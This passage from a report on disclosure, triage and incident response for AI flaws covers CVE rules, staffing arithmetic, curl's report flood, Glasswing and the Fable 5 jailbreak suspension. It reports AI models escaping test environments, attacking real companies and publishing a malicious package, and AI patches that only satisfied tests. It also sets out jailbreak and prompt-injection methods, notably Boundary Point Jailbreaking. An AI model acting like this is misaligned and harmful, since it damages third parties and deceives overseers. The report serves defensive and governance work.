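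Both sides could be right about the facts, since developers can use STDIO safely and many didn't. For comparison, CVE rules advise treating a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or has surprising, poorly documented effects on security, but they exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. By that standard, a page explaining the risk is a good defence only if developers know about the risk. More than ten serious vulnerabilities in separate products suggest that many did not, so there is a good case for a safer default even if the protocol has no vulnerability in the strict sense.

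It was also unclear whom OX should have asked. Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, about four months before OX published. ITPro still described Anthropic as the protocol's maintainer. Anthropic presumably kept a lot of influence over the standard, but the foundation, which has several large members, may have had to agree to any change.

The evidence for a second case from the same month is thinner. NVIDIA researchers showed that a malicious software package could detect that it was running inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The package then wrote a file of standing instructions, which the agent followed in every code change it proposed. According to *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* (practiceoverflow, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of both companies, OpenAI also called this expected behaviour. OpenAI's position is understandable,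 because a developer who installs a malicious package has already let an attacker run code. But the package makes an agent that the developer trusts write the malicious changes, and reviewers may examine those changes less carefully than a stranger's.

When a vendor calls a behaviour intended, it accepts a risk, much of which falls on its customers. That can be reasonable if customers know about the risk and can protect themselves. A deployer that gets this answer should assume it is now responsible for handling the flaw, and should ask exactly what the vendor expects its customers to do.

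### CVE identifiers for flaws in models

The number of CVE identifiers that a flaw receives can affect who has to fix it. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier. If products are vulnerable because they follow the same specification, each gets its own identifier as long as there is a secure way to follow that specification. If there isn't, a single identifier covers the specification. As Spring and colleagues point out, a single identifier makes it clear that the specification's designers have to act. The MCP findings led to a separate identifier for each product. That fits the view that developers can use STDIO safely, although the rules also call for separate identifiers when nobody is sure whether a secure way exists.

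CERT/CC had faced a harder version of this question with its warning about models trained by gradient descent. Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, concluded that, by the letter of the rules at the time, the flaw should have a CVE identifier. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would cover the whole method. MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, was a precedent because it had an identifier for a weakness in its mathematics. But nobody owns gradient descent, whereas the standards body that had specified MD5 could stand in for the vendor.

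Several CERT/CC analysts opposed giving the problem a CVE identifier. Many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, but the only known remedy was to surround the model with other defences. The analysts thought the problem belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which catalogues types of mistake rather than vulnerabilities in particular products.

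Spring and colleagues also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a patterned T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely used models that detect people in images. An identifier for one of those models could come with specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools those cameras is harder to make. But developers had copied and adapted both models many times, and there was no list of the products that used them. Every trained model was also vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so each new one would already have had an identifier open against it when it was released. Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation for or against either kind of identifier.

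In practice, identifiers have mostly gone to products. In October 2025, a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most AI issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. The group was drafting a guide to when such issues should get identifiers. In the coding platform GitLab, for example, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a record that software teams use to track work. The leak was recorded as a vulnerability in GitLab's product, CVE-2024-3303. The record lists the affected and fixed versions, so customers can see which version to install, according to GCVE's *CWE 1427*. A CWE entry covers the general mistake of building prompts so that a model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. An employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted that entry in 2024, according to CIRCL's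 *Common Weakness Enumeration*. This arrangement is close to what the CERT/CC analysts wanted.

The garden furniture shop's leak would fit the same pattern. The connector's single key would probably qualify for an identifier, because the firm can fix it and other shops have to install the new version. The model's tendency to obey hidden text would probably not get its own.

Under current rules, the people who assign CVE identifiers can't refuse one solely because the technology is AI, and they should assign one even if no fix exists. But a vulnerability has to have some effect on security, so a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text may not qualify, just as it may score zero under CVSS. An identifier also has to be withdrawn if nobody discloses the vulnerability publicly, so a jailbreak can't keep its identifier if the developer keeps it secret indefinitely.

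The supplier normally gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If a vulnerability is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, has somebody else assign the identifier. If the report is still private and the supplier says there is no vulnerability, the reporter has to use the dispute process. Anthropic gained the authority to assign identifiers for its own software and services on 28 July 2026 (Callahan, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026). A CISA official had earlier called for AI companies to be more closely involved in the CVE programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). Anthropic's new status should make it easier to get identifiers for bugs in its programming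 tools, but it also means that Anthropic usually makes the first decision about its own products, as many conventional software vendors do.

Even organisations whose job is to assign vulnerability identifiers sometimes disagree about which of them should do it. CVE Board minutes describe several of them pointing at one another over urgent public vulnerabilities, which members call the "Spider-Man" effect. The CVE programme has been testing a shared channel called "Dibs", where they can coordinate who takes a case.

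### Telling every affected developer

A jailbreak that works on four companies' models needs four fixes, and assigning it an identifier wouldn't produce any of them. Somebody has to tell all four companies, preferably before any of them publishes details that would help attackers exploit the others' models.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project maintains official development kits for several programming languages, and a flaw in one often exists in others because they share a design. According to the project's security page, whoever receives a report checks whether other kits are affected and works with their maintainers to release the fixes together. If the specification itself is at fault, they take the problem to the specification's maintainers. This coordination works partly because the maintainers belong to one project and can read one another's code.

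Competing model providers have fewer ways to check each other's products. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use it heavily and to publish how much they do. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member normally reaches the others. The confidentiality agreements in some bounties also leave it unclear whether the researcher who found the jailbreak may tell the other companies.

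Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC's work for software. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade them on a common scale. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the flaws before the researcher could publish. During that time, it could host shared examples for training classifiers. Afterwards, it would credit the researcher, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's fixes took.

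The shared examples may be the most useful part. A few examples can be enough to retrain a classifier, so a report about one company's model could protect several other companies' models within days. Parts of the system already exist. For example, the FLARE-AI form can send reports to CERT/CC.

The clearinghouse would have serious problems of its own. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models. Developers might hesitate to cooperate with a body that alerts governments immediately, especially after the US government's reported suspension of Fable 5. Waiting for the slowest company would keep researchers silent for longer, but letting them publish sooner would expose that company's users. CERT/CC has dealt with similar conflicts over software for decades, so they are probably manageable, but a clearinghouse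 without legal powers couldn't make any developer repair its model.

The proposal also includes little about deployers. The clearinghouse would notify developers and governments, but not the garden furniture shop. Unless the model provider passed on the warning, the shop would not learn that its assistant was vulnerable. The provider might not know which customers had connected the model to an order database.

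## How many people does triage need, and with what skills?

A fix owner can't do much with a report until somebody has checked it, and checking takes hours of skilled work. To estimate how many analysts it needs, an organisation has to know how many reports arrive each week, how long an average report takes to check, and how many hours a week an analyst can spend on reports.

Suppose a company gets 40 reports a week, and each takes an average of six hours to reproduce, test and rate. That is 240 hours of work. An analyst on a 40-hour week might have 25 hours left for it after meetings, handovers, training and leave, so the company needs 240 ÷ 25 = 9.6 analysts, or about ten. These figures are illustrative, and a company should use its own. The time per report also varies widely. An analyst can close an empty report in five minutes, while a jailbreak that needs hundreds of test runs and an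 expert to read the answers may take days.

### Why a fully occupied team is slow

Ten analysts can supply 250 hours a week, so 240 hours of reports would take up 96% of their time. Reports arrive irregularly, and a team with almost no spare hours can't catch up after a busy week.

The simplest queueing model shows how large the effect is. It has one analyst, who takes reports in order of arrival. Reports arrive at random, and handling times vary widely around an average, *S*. The analyst's utilisation, ρ, is the share of her working time that reports take up. A new report has to wait for all the reports ahead of it, each of which will take *S* on average, so if there are *L* of them, the average wait is *W* = *L* × *S*. But *L* also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the total time a report spends with the analyst, which is *W* + *S*. Since the arrival rate times *S* is ρ, this gives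 *W* = ρ(*W* + *S*), and therefore:

*W* = *S* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

| Utilisation | Average wait as a multiple of handling time | Wait for a six-hour report, at 25 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 14 hours, or just under three working days |
| 80% | 4 | 24 hours, or about a week |
| 90% | 9 | 54 hours, or just over two weeks |
| 96% | 24 | 144 hours, or nearly six weeks |

A team that shares one queue does much better than this, because each report goes to whoever is free first. Under the same assumptions, with ten interchangeable analysts who are each busy 96% of the time, a report would wait only about twice the handling time. But the people who triage AI flaws are often not interchangeable. If only one of the ten can judge whether an answer about viruses is dangerous, biology reports form a separate queue for her. When she is busy 90% of the time, they wait two weeks, even if her colleagues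 have nothing to do. Specialists therefore need more spare time than generalists, or a second person who can do the same job.

How long a report waits also depends on the order in which the analyst works. Suppose one report in ten is severe, a quick first look is enough to spot it, and the analyst always takes severe reports next. At 90% utilisation, the wait for severe reports then falls from about nine times the time it takes to handle a report to about one. The wait for other reports rises slightly, to about ten times the handling time.

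No way of ordering the reports helps if the work exceeds the team's capacity. If reports rise from 40 to 50 a week, the ten analysts fall behind by 50 hours of work, or about eight reports, every week. After three months, more than 100 reports are waiting. Fourteen analysts could handle the increase, but at 40 reports a week they would be only about 69% busy, which a manager looking for savings might mistake for overstaffing.

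### Skills a conventional PSIRT may lack

AI products still need a PSIRT's usual staff, who can reproduce a software bug, talk to researchers and coordinate a release. These products also require additional skills, which are harder to find in one person.

Machine-learning engineers can recreate the exact input the model received, find out which classifier missed an attack, and prepare data to retrain that classifier. Evaluation specialists decide how many attempts a test needs, write the script that runs them, and check that the automatic grader agrees with a human reader. In a small company, one engineer may do both jobs.

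Domain experts judge whether an answer gives anyone real help. Their judgment can change a severity rating completely, as it might have done with the Amazon report that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes an account in The Atlantic in which Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, said Anthropic had shown her the White House's report on the jailbreak. Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, said Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". She saw this as ordinary defensive work, though an analyst with no background in security might see it as a safeguard failure. Biology needs equally qualified experts, who are hard to recruit at short notice because the company may have to vet them before showing them a dangerous answer.

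Legal staff advise on what evidence the company may keep. When a report involves child sexual abuse material, child-safety specialists have to take over at once because holding it carries legal risk. Other analysts should know to stop, leave the material where it is and hand over the case. The work can be distressing, so the company needs more than one of these specialists and should limit how long each one works on these cases without a break.

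A deployer needs fewer kinds of skills. The pharmacy from the earlier examples needs a pharmacist who can tell whether a dose the chatbot recommends is dangerous, an engineer who can change the chatbot or switch it off, and a lawyer to call. It doesn't need anyone who can train a model.

### On-call cover, and what companies disclose

Serious reports also arrive at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk all the time takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, or five or six once the company allows for holidays and illness. Even then, only one generalist is on duty at a time, with no biologist or child-safety specialist. It is cheaper to have six people take turns carrying a phone for a week, with a list of specialists they may wake. This works only if the phone rings rarely, so the company needs narrow rules for which reports trigger a call.

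Companies disclose little about the size or skills of their triage teams. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. On 30 June 2026, after the suspension, it announced that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. It also promised to provide technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to dedicate teams to research with the government. These roles may draw on the same small pool of experts. Anthropic also reported that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

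None of these statements includes a headcount. Doubling could mean going from five people to ten or from 50 to 100, and most of those people were presumably building safeguards rather than reading reports. The announcement shows that a large developer can find staff quickly by taking them from other work. Anthropic didn't say whether those staff stayed after the launch, when reports were only starting to arrive.

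### What happened to curl

The best public record of a team under pressure comes from curl, a free, non-AI tool for transferring data. The project estimates that perhaps 30 billion copies are installed in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and writes in detail about the security reports it receives.

In September 2025, curl had a security team of seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Somebody usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several team members. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

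Many of the bad reports came from people who had asked an AI model to find something and submitted the result unchecked. According to LWN, Stenberg tried to discourage them by adding a question about whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four honest answers. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The curl project finally stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and left HackerOne.

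It returned to HackerOne in March without the bounty. The junk had mostly gone, but the number of reports doubled. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance, and about 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty may have driven away people hoping for easy money, while better AI models made it much easier for everyone else to find real bugs.

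By May, reports were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg writes that handling each one involves verifying the claim, assessing its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the bug first appeared, writing an advisory, and discussing all of it with the researcher and the team. He had already been working about 50 hours a week and was now working more, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he wrote that assessing a report takes hours to days and that higher-quality reports take longer. An analyst can dismiss an invented function name in minutes but has to follow a detailed and mostly correct argument to the end.

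The team then stopped taking reports for July. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) told researchers that their findings would have to wait until August, and that in an emergency only customers with a paid support contract would get help. The break did the maintainers good, but it didn't reduce the number of reports coming in. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026 reported about ten new ones a day in one week that month. At the illustrative six hours per report, 70 reports a week would need 17 full-time analysts.

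Since 26 October, the curl project has required researchers to file reports of low or medium severity publicly. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), hoped that outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes, and conceded that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit the vulnerabilities. The team had considered ignoring the least serious vulnerabilities, but decided against it because the CVE Program's rules would allow somebody else to assign the identifiers.

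A test in November showed that a report can be well documented and still be wrong about whether a bug is a vulnerability. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Each included a way to reproduce it, and many had a suggested patch (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The team confirmed 11% of the claims, below curl's average for the year. Ordinary bugs made up 80%, compared with about 43% of the other reports Stenberg had counted in 2026. These bugs may be worth fixing, but they were labelled as security problems and went to the most overworked people in the project.

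### Bigger organisations have the same problem

Microsoft has far more staff than curl, but it also receives far more reports. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, recounts a conference talk by Joe Miller on running Microsoft's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%. At 24% and one hour per report, ruling these out takes about 2,400 hours a month, enough to occupy about 22 people with 25 productive hours a week each.

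In July 2026, the CVE Program held an online forum on vulnerabilities found with AI, and more than 700 people registered. Participants described volumes ten or more times higher than before, backlogs, missed repair deadlines and burnout, and they identified triage as the main bottleneck. They often had more to fix but no extra staff. Some said AI had also helped, especially with drafting records and reproducing bugs, but for most this didn't make up for the added volume. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and people with a backlog are more likely to attend such an event, so the forum is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

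Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, provides harder numbers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
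| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step". The maintainers had patched about an eighth of what they received. Not all reports went through every stage, as 3,225 reached maintainers without outside review. The firms had reviewed only 1,862 first, fewer than a third of the findings they had confirmed. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates, and others were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

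Changes in Anthropic's counts show how hard it is to keep track of findings. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones (*About this dashboard*, 2026). A few months earlier, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger and found 421 patched vulnerabilities on one and 202 on the other (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). He also found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Slow triage creates some of its own work, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else has already dealt with it.

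### Does a flood of reports mean more danger?

Some specialists think the alarm about volume is misplaced. In "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", a talk at the CVE Program's forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the catalogue is growing mostly because people are getting better at finding and recording existing bugs, and that only a small fraction of them need urgent action.

The evidence so far supports him. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and could confirm exploitation of only 14 (1.3%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Severity ratings also exaggerate the danger. Among the Glasswing findings for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the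 maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. At curl, more than nine in ten submissions over the last few years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity. However, the exploitation figure counts only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers may not yet have exploited the newest bugs.

The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it still determines how much work there is. In the autumn, curl received its first report of a high-severity vulnerability since 2023 and brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). Someone had to read the reports of those too in order to judge their severity. The sensible response is to look briefly at every report first, then do full triage in order of severity.

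### Which lessons apply to AI flaws

The same arithmetic applies to reports of flaws in AI systems. AI has made convincing jailbreak reports almost effortless to write too, and a model can produce and test variants of a prompt all night. As in ordinary software, plausible reports that turn out to be wrong will take more time to triage than obvious junk. Many reports will also be accurate about what happened but wrong about its importance. A transcript in which a chatbot explains some chemistry proves only that it gave the answer, and an expert still has to judge whether that matters. Similarly, curl's 45 reproducible findings proved only that the program did something unexpected.

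The comparison with curl does not extend to repair. Stenberg finds that a vulnerability is usually quick to fix once he has confirmed it. A jailbreak may be easier to confirm than to fix, since the fix may take weeks of classifier training and testing. A company that follows curl's example and assigns all its new staff to triage could end up with many triaged jailbreaks that nobody is fixing.

Jailbreaks also don't run out the way software bugs can. Each bug the curl team fixes leaves one fewer to find, and Stenberg expects reports to slow eventually. But new phrasings can get around a jailbreak fix, and each new model brings new weaknesses. An AI provider should therefore plan for a permanent team, while a software project might reasonably hope to need only a temporary one.

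Two of the measures curl took to cope with reports would be much riskier for an AI company. Closing the inbox for a month would leave a dangerous jailbreak working for that month, and a company selling the model, unlike a volunteer project, can pay for cover. Handling reports in public works for minor bugs because a patch usually follows soon, but people with no technical skill can use a public jailbreak at once, either against any user of the model or to do harm with the model's help. A company could still publicly handle reports of harmless failures, such as a chatbot that can be made to swear.

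### Automated triage and stricter evidence rules

AI can take over some of the repetitive work. A script can run a reported prompt 300 times, try it on other models and group it with similar reports. This is easier to automate for a chatbot than for software that someone has to install first. If it cut the average handling time from six hours to four, the ten analysts would be busy 64% of the time instead of 96%, and the queue would almost disappear.

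Letting a model decide which reports are valid is riskier. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the CVE forum that models can misclassify findings, fail without clear signs, or be manipulated. Models do better at scoring severity when they assess each part of the score against written criteria instead of producing a number directly. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are developing a more modest tool called MINT, which checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the report against the project's rules, and writes a summary for a human to verify.

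Reports of AI flaws are especially likely to manipulate a triage model, because they contain the attack being reported, which may work on the model too. A malicious reporter could also add an instruction to mark every similar report as a duplicate. The model should therefore be able to sort and summarise reports but not close them, send messages or open other confidential reports. Analysts should regularly recheck a random sample of the reports it ranked lowest.

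Requiring evidence moves some of the work back to the reporter. Speakers at the forum asked for a short description, a working demonstration and, where possible, a proposed patch. curl now tells reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own voice instead of pasting long AI-generated text. For an AI flaw, a company could reasonably ask for the full conversation, the model version and the success rate, which are hard to supply without running the attack. Asking whether the reporter used AI is much less useful, as curl found, and the answer would tell an analyst little now that good reporters use AI too.

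Rules that are too strict keep out reports of real flaws. Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, points out that a false alarm wastes an hour, whereas a company that wrongly rejects a real report misses the bug and may lose the researcher's goodwill. He accepts limits on submissions as a way to gain time, but calls them a "bandaid" in the long run. An ordinary customer who saw the pharmacy's chatbot recommend a double dose may have only one screenshot. The company should make it easy for her to attach the rest of the record, and should not reject her report because she didn't run a test.

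### Outsourced triage and engineers reserved for repairs

Hiring outside firms adds capacity faster than recruiting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how six such firms review the project's findings. They reproduce each bug, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Outside firms can establish that a bug exists, but they are less able to judge whether it matters to the people who run the software.

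An outsider triaging AI flaws may also lack the logs, the system prompt and permission to see dangerous answers. A company could reasonably send outside firms the ordinary software bugs and the first reproduction of simple prompt injections, and keep jailbreaks involving weapons with a few vetted experts. It would still need its own staff to check the contractors' rejections and decide what to fix. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches, so faster triage would only have left more reports waiting for patches.

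Reserving engineers for repairs addresses that stage directly. If 15% of the 40 weekly reports are valid, roughly curl's rate in the spring, the company has six repairs to make a week. If each takes 20 hours to build and test, it needs 120 hours a week, or about five engineers in addition to its ten analysts. The 20-hour figure is also illustrative, and probably low for repairs that involve retraining. When no engineers are reserved for repairs, new reports tend to take priority over unfinished repairs. In a vendor-commissioned survey covered by IT Brief New Zealand, 66% of security practitioners spent more than half their time validating findings instead of fixing them. According to HackerOne figures that Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI Metric*, quotes from The Wall Street Journal, submissions rose 76% and the average time to fix a bug rose from 160 to 230 days.

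Code ownership makes a large difference to repair speed. While volunteers worked slowly through Glasswing's reports, companies used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the gap to the companies fixing their own code, without going through outside maintainers. Model providers and deployers can also directly fix the parts of a product they control, so a long repair queue is harder for them to justify than for curl.

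AI can write many of the patches. Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them all. But when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, on six complex vulnerabilities in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the models rarely produced a complete fix. Often they closed only some of the routes to the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. A classifier trained on too few variants of a jailbreak fails in much the same way, so the reserved engineers have to spend some of their hours attacking their own fixes.

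## What happens when a report cannot wait?

Sometimes a company doesn't have time to sort reports by severity before acting, because attackers are already using a flaw, a dangerous technique has become public, or a government demands action. Staff then have to decide within hours whether to restrict the product, often before they know how serious the flaw is or whom it has affected.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

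On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend software. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe to release publicly because it has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore, at worst, give anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

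Amazon researchers soon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Jailbreak reports from Amazon and several other companies reached US officials within days of the model's release, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials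 had offered only verbal evidence. It had to infer which report lay behind the order. It argued that no developer could release a new model if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

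The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but Anthropic considers it too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic gave no figure for how many additional harmless coding requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms. The 99% figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks.

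Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the safeguards were already strong when the government ordered the restriction.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's main evidence that the jailbreak was minor is its finding that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results. All eight models it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration, and several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the same vulnerabilities. On this evidence, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still use other models to do everything Amazon had demonstrated.

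The government's reasons are known mostly secondhand. According to CNAS, the administration said that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. These are reasons to take the report seriously and to doubt that Anthropic would act quickly, but they don't show how much harm the jailbreak could do.

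Officials may have been less worried about Amazon's examples than about what else the same technique could unlock. Tests on other models can't resolve that concern. Somebody would have to try the technique on harder and more dangerous tasks, to see whether Fable 5 would do things that no other public model could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. The public evidence favours this view, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

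There were also good reasons to expect worse jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It takes harmful prompts that the target model refuses and randomly distorts their text until some get through. The attacker then adds text to the prompts and adjusts it to keep the share that gets through high while gradually removing the distortion, until the prompts work in their normal wording. CNAS reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks within days.

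### What a severity scale and prior authority would have changed

Anthropic published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale only after the suspension. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored zero for capability gain and therefore received the lowest rating. Officials might have rejected the zero, but CAISI could have checked it by running the same tasks on other models. For the scale to settle the dispute, the government would also have had to share its evidence with Anthropic.

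CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for such reports. Their staff would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Three of these resemble parts of Anthropic's scale: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, *depth*, is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task can do much more damage through an agent.

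CNAS also proposes matching the response to the rating. The mildest response is to patch the jailbreak, and the strongest is to cut off public access. In between, a developer could make broader changes to its safeguards or limit access to people whose identity it has verified. In June, Anthropic couldn't limit access this way because it had no system for checking nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners shut out Americans too.

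Anthropic could also have taken another intermediate step by sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, as it already did with most biology questions. This would have annoyed many programmers, but everyone could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. The government might have insisted on a full suspension anyway, and nobody at Anthropic could have overruled a legal directive. Giving someone the authority in advance to restrict cybersecurity requests would have helped most in the days before the directive, when that person could have restricted them while colleagues tested the report.

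Anthropic has since proposed a rule for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Under this rule, Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as staff confirmed the severity. The rule is sensible but applies to very few cases, and the Amazon report would not have come close to qualifying. A company also needs rules for serious reports that it hasn't yet confirmed.

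### Finding out how far a problem extends

After restricting a product, a company has to find out whether the same problem has occurred before and who was affected. For a jailbreak, staff can search stored conversations for other uses of the technique. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly for this purpose, and concedes that the policy hurts it somewhat with customers. A search that starts six weeks after an attack will find no trace of it in those records.

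Anthropic's search for unauthorised access by its own models shows how easily such a search can miss something. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by checking its own cybersecurity tests. These are often *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text.

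Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. Staff started it on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day, they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They told the affected organisations on 27 July, though they had trouble reaching one. The two they reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published an account on 30 July.

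In all three incidents, a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude was told in the prompt that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

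The first search had missed some transcripts. It covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and staff relied on AI agents to search them because there was so much material and they wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. One recorded a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. The earliest known incident was therefore about three months older than Anthropic had first reported.

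Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

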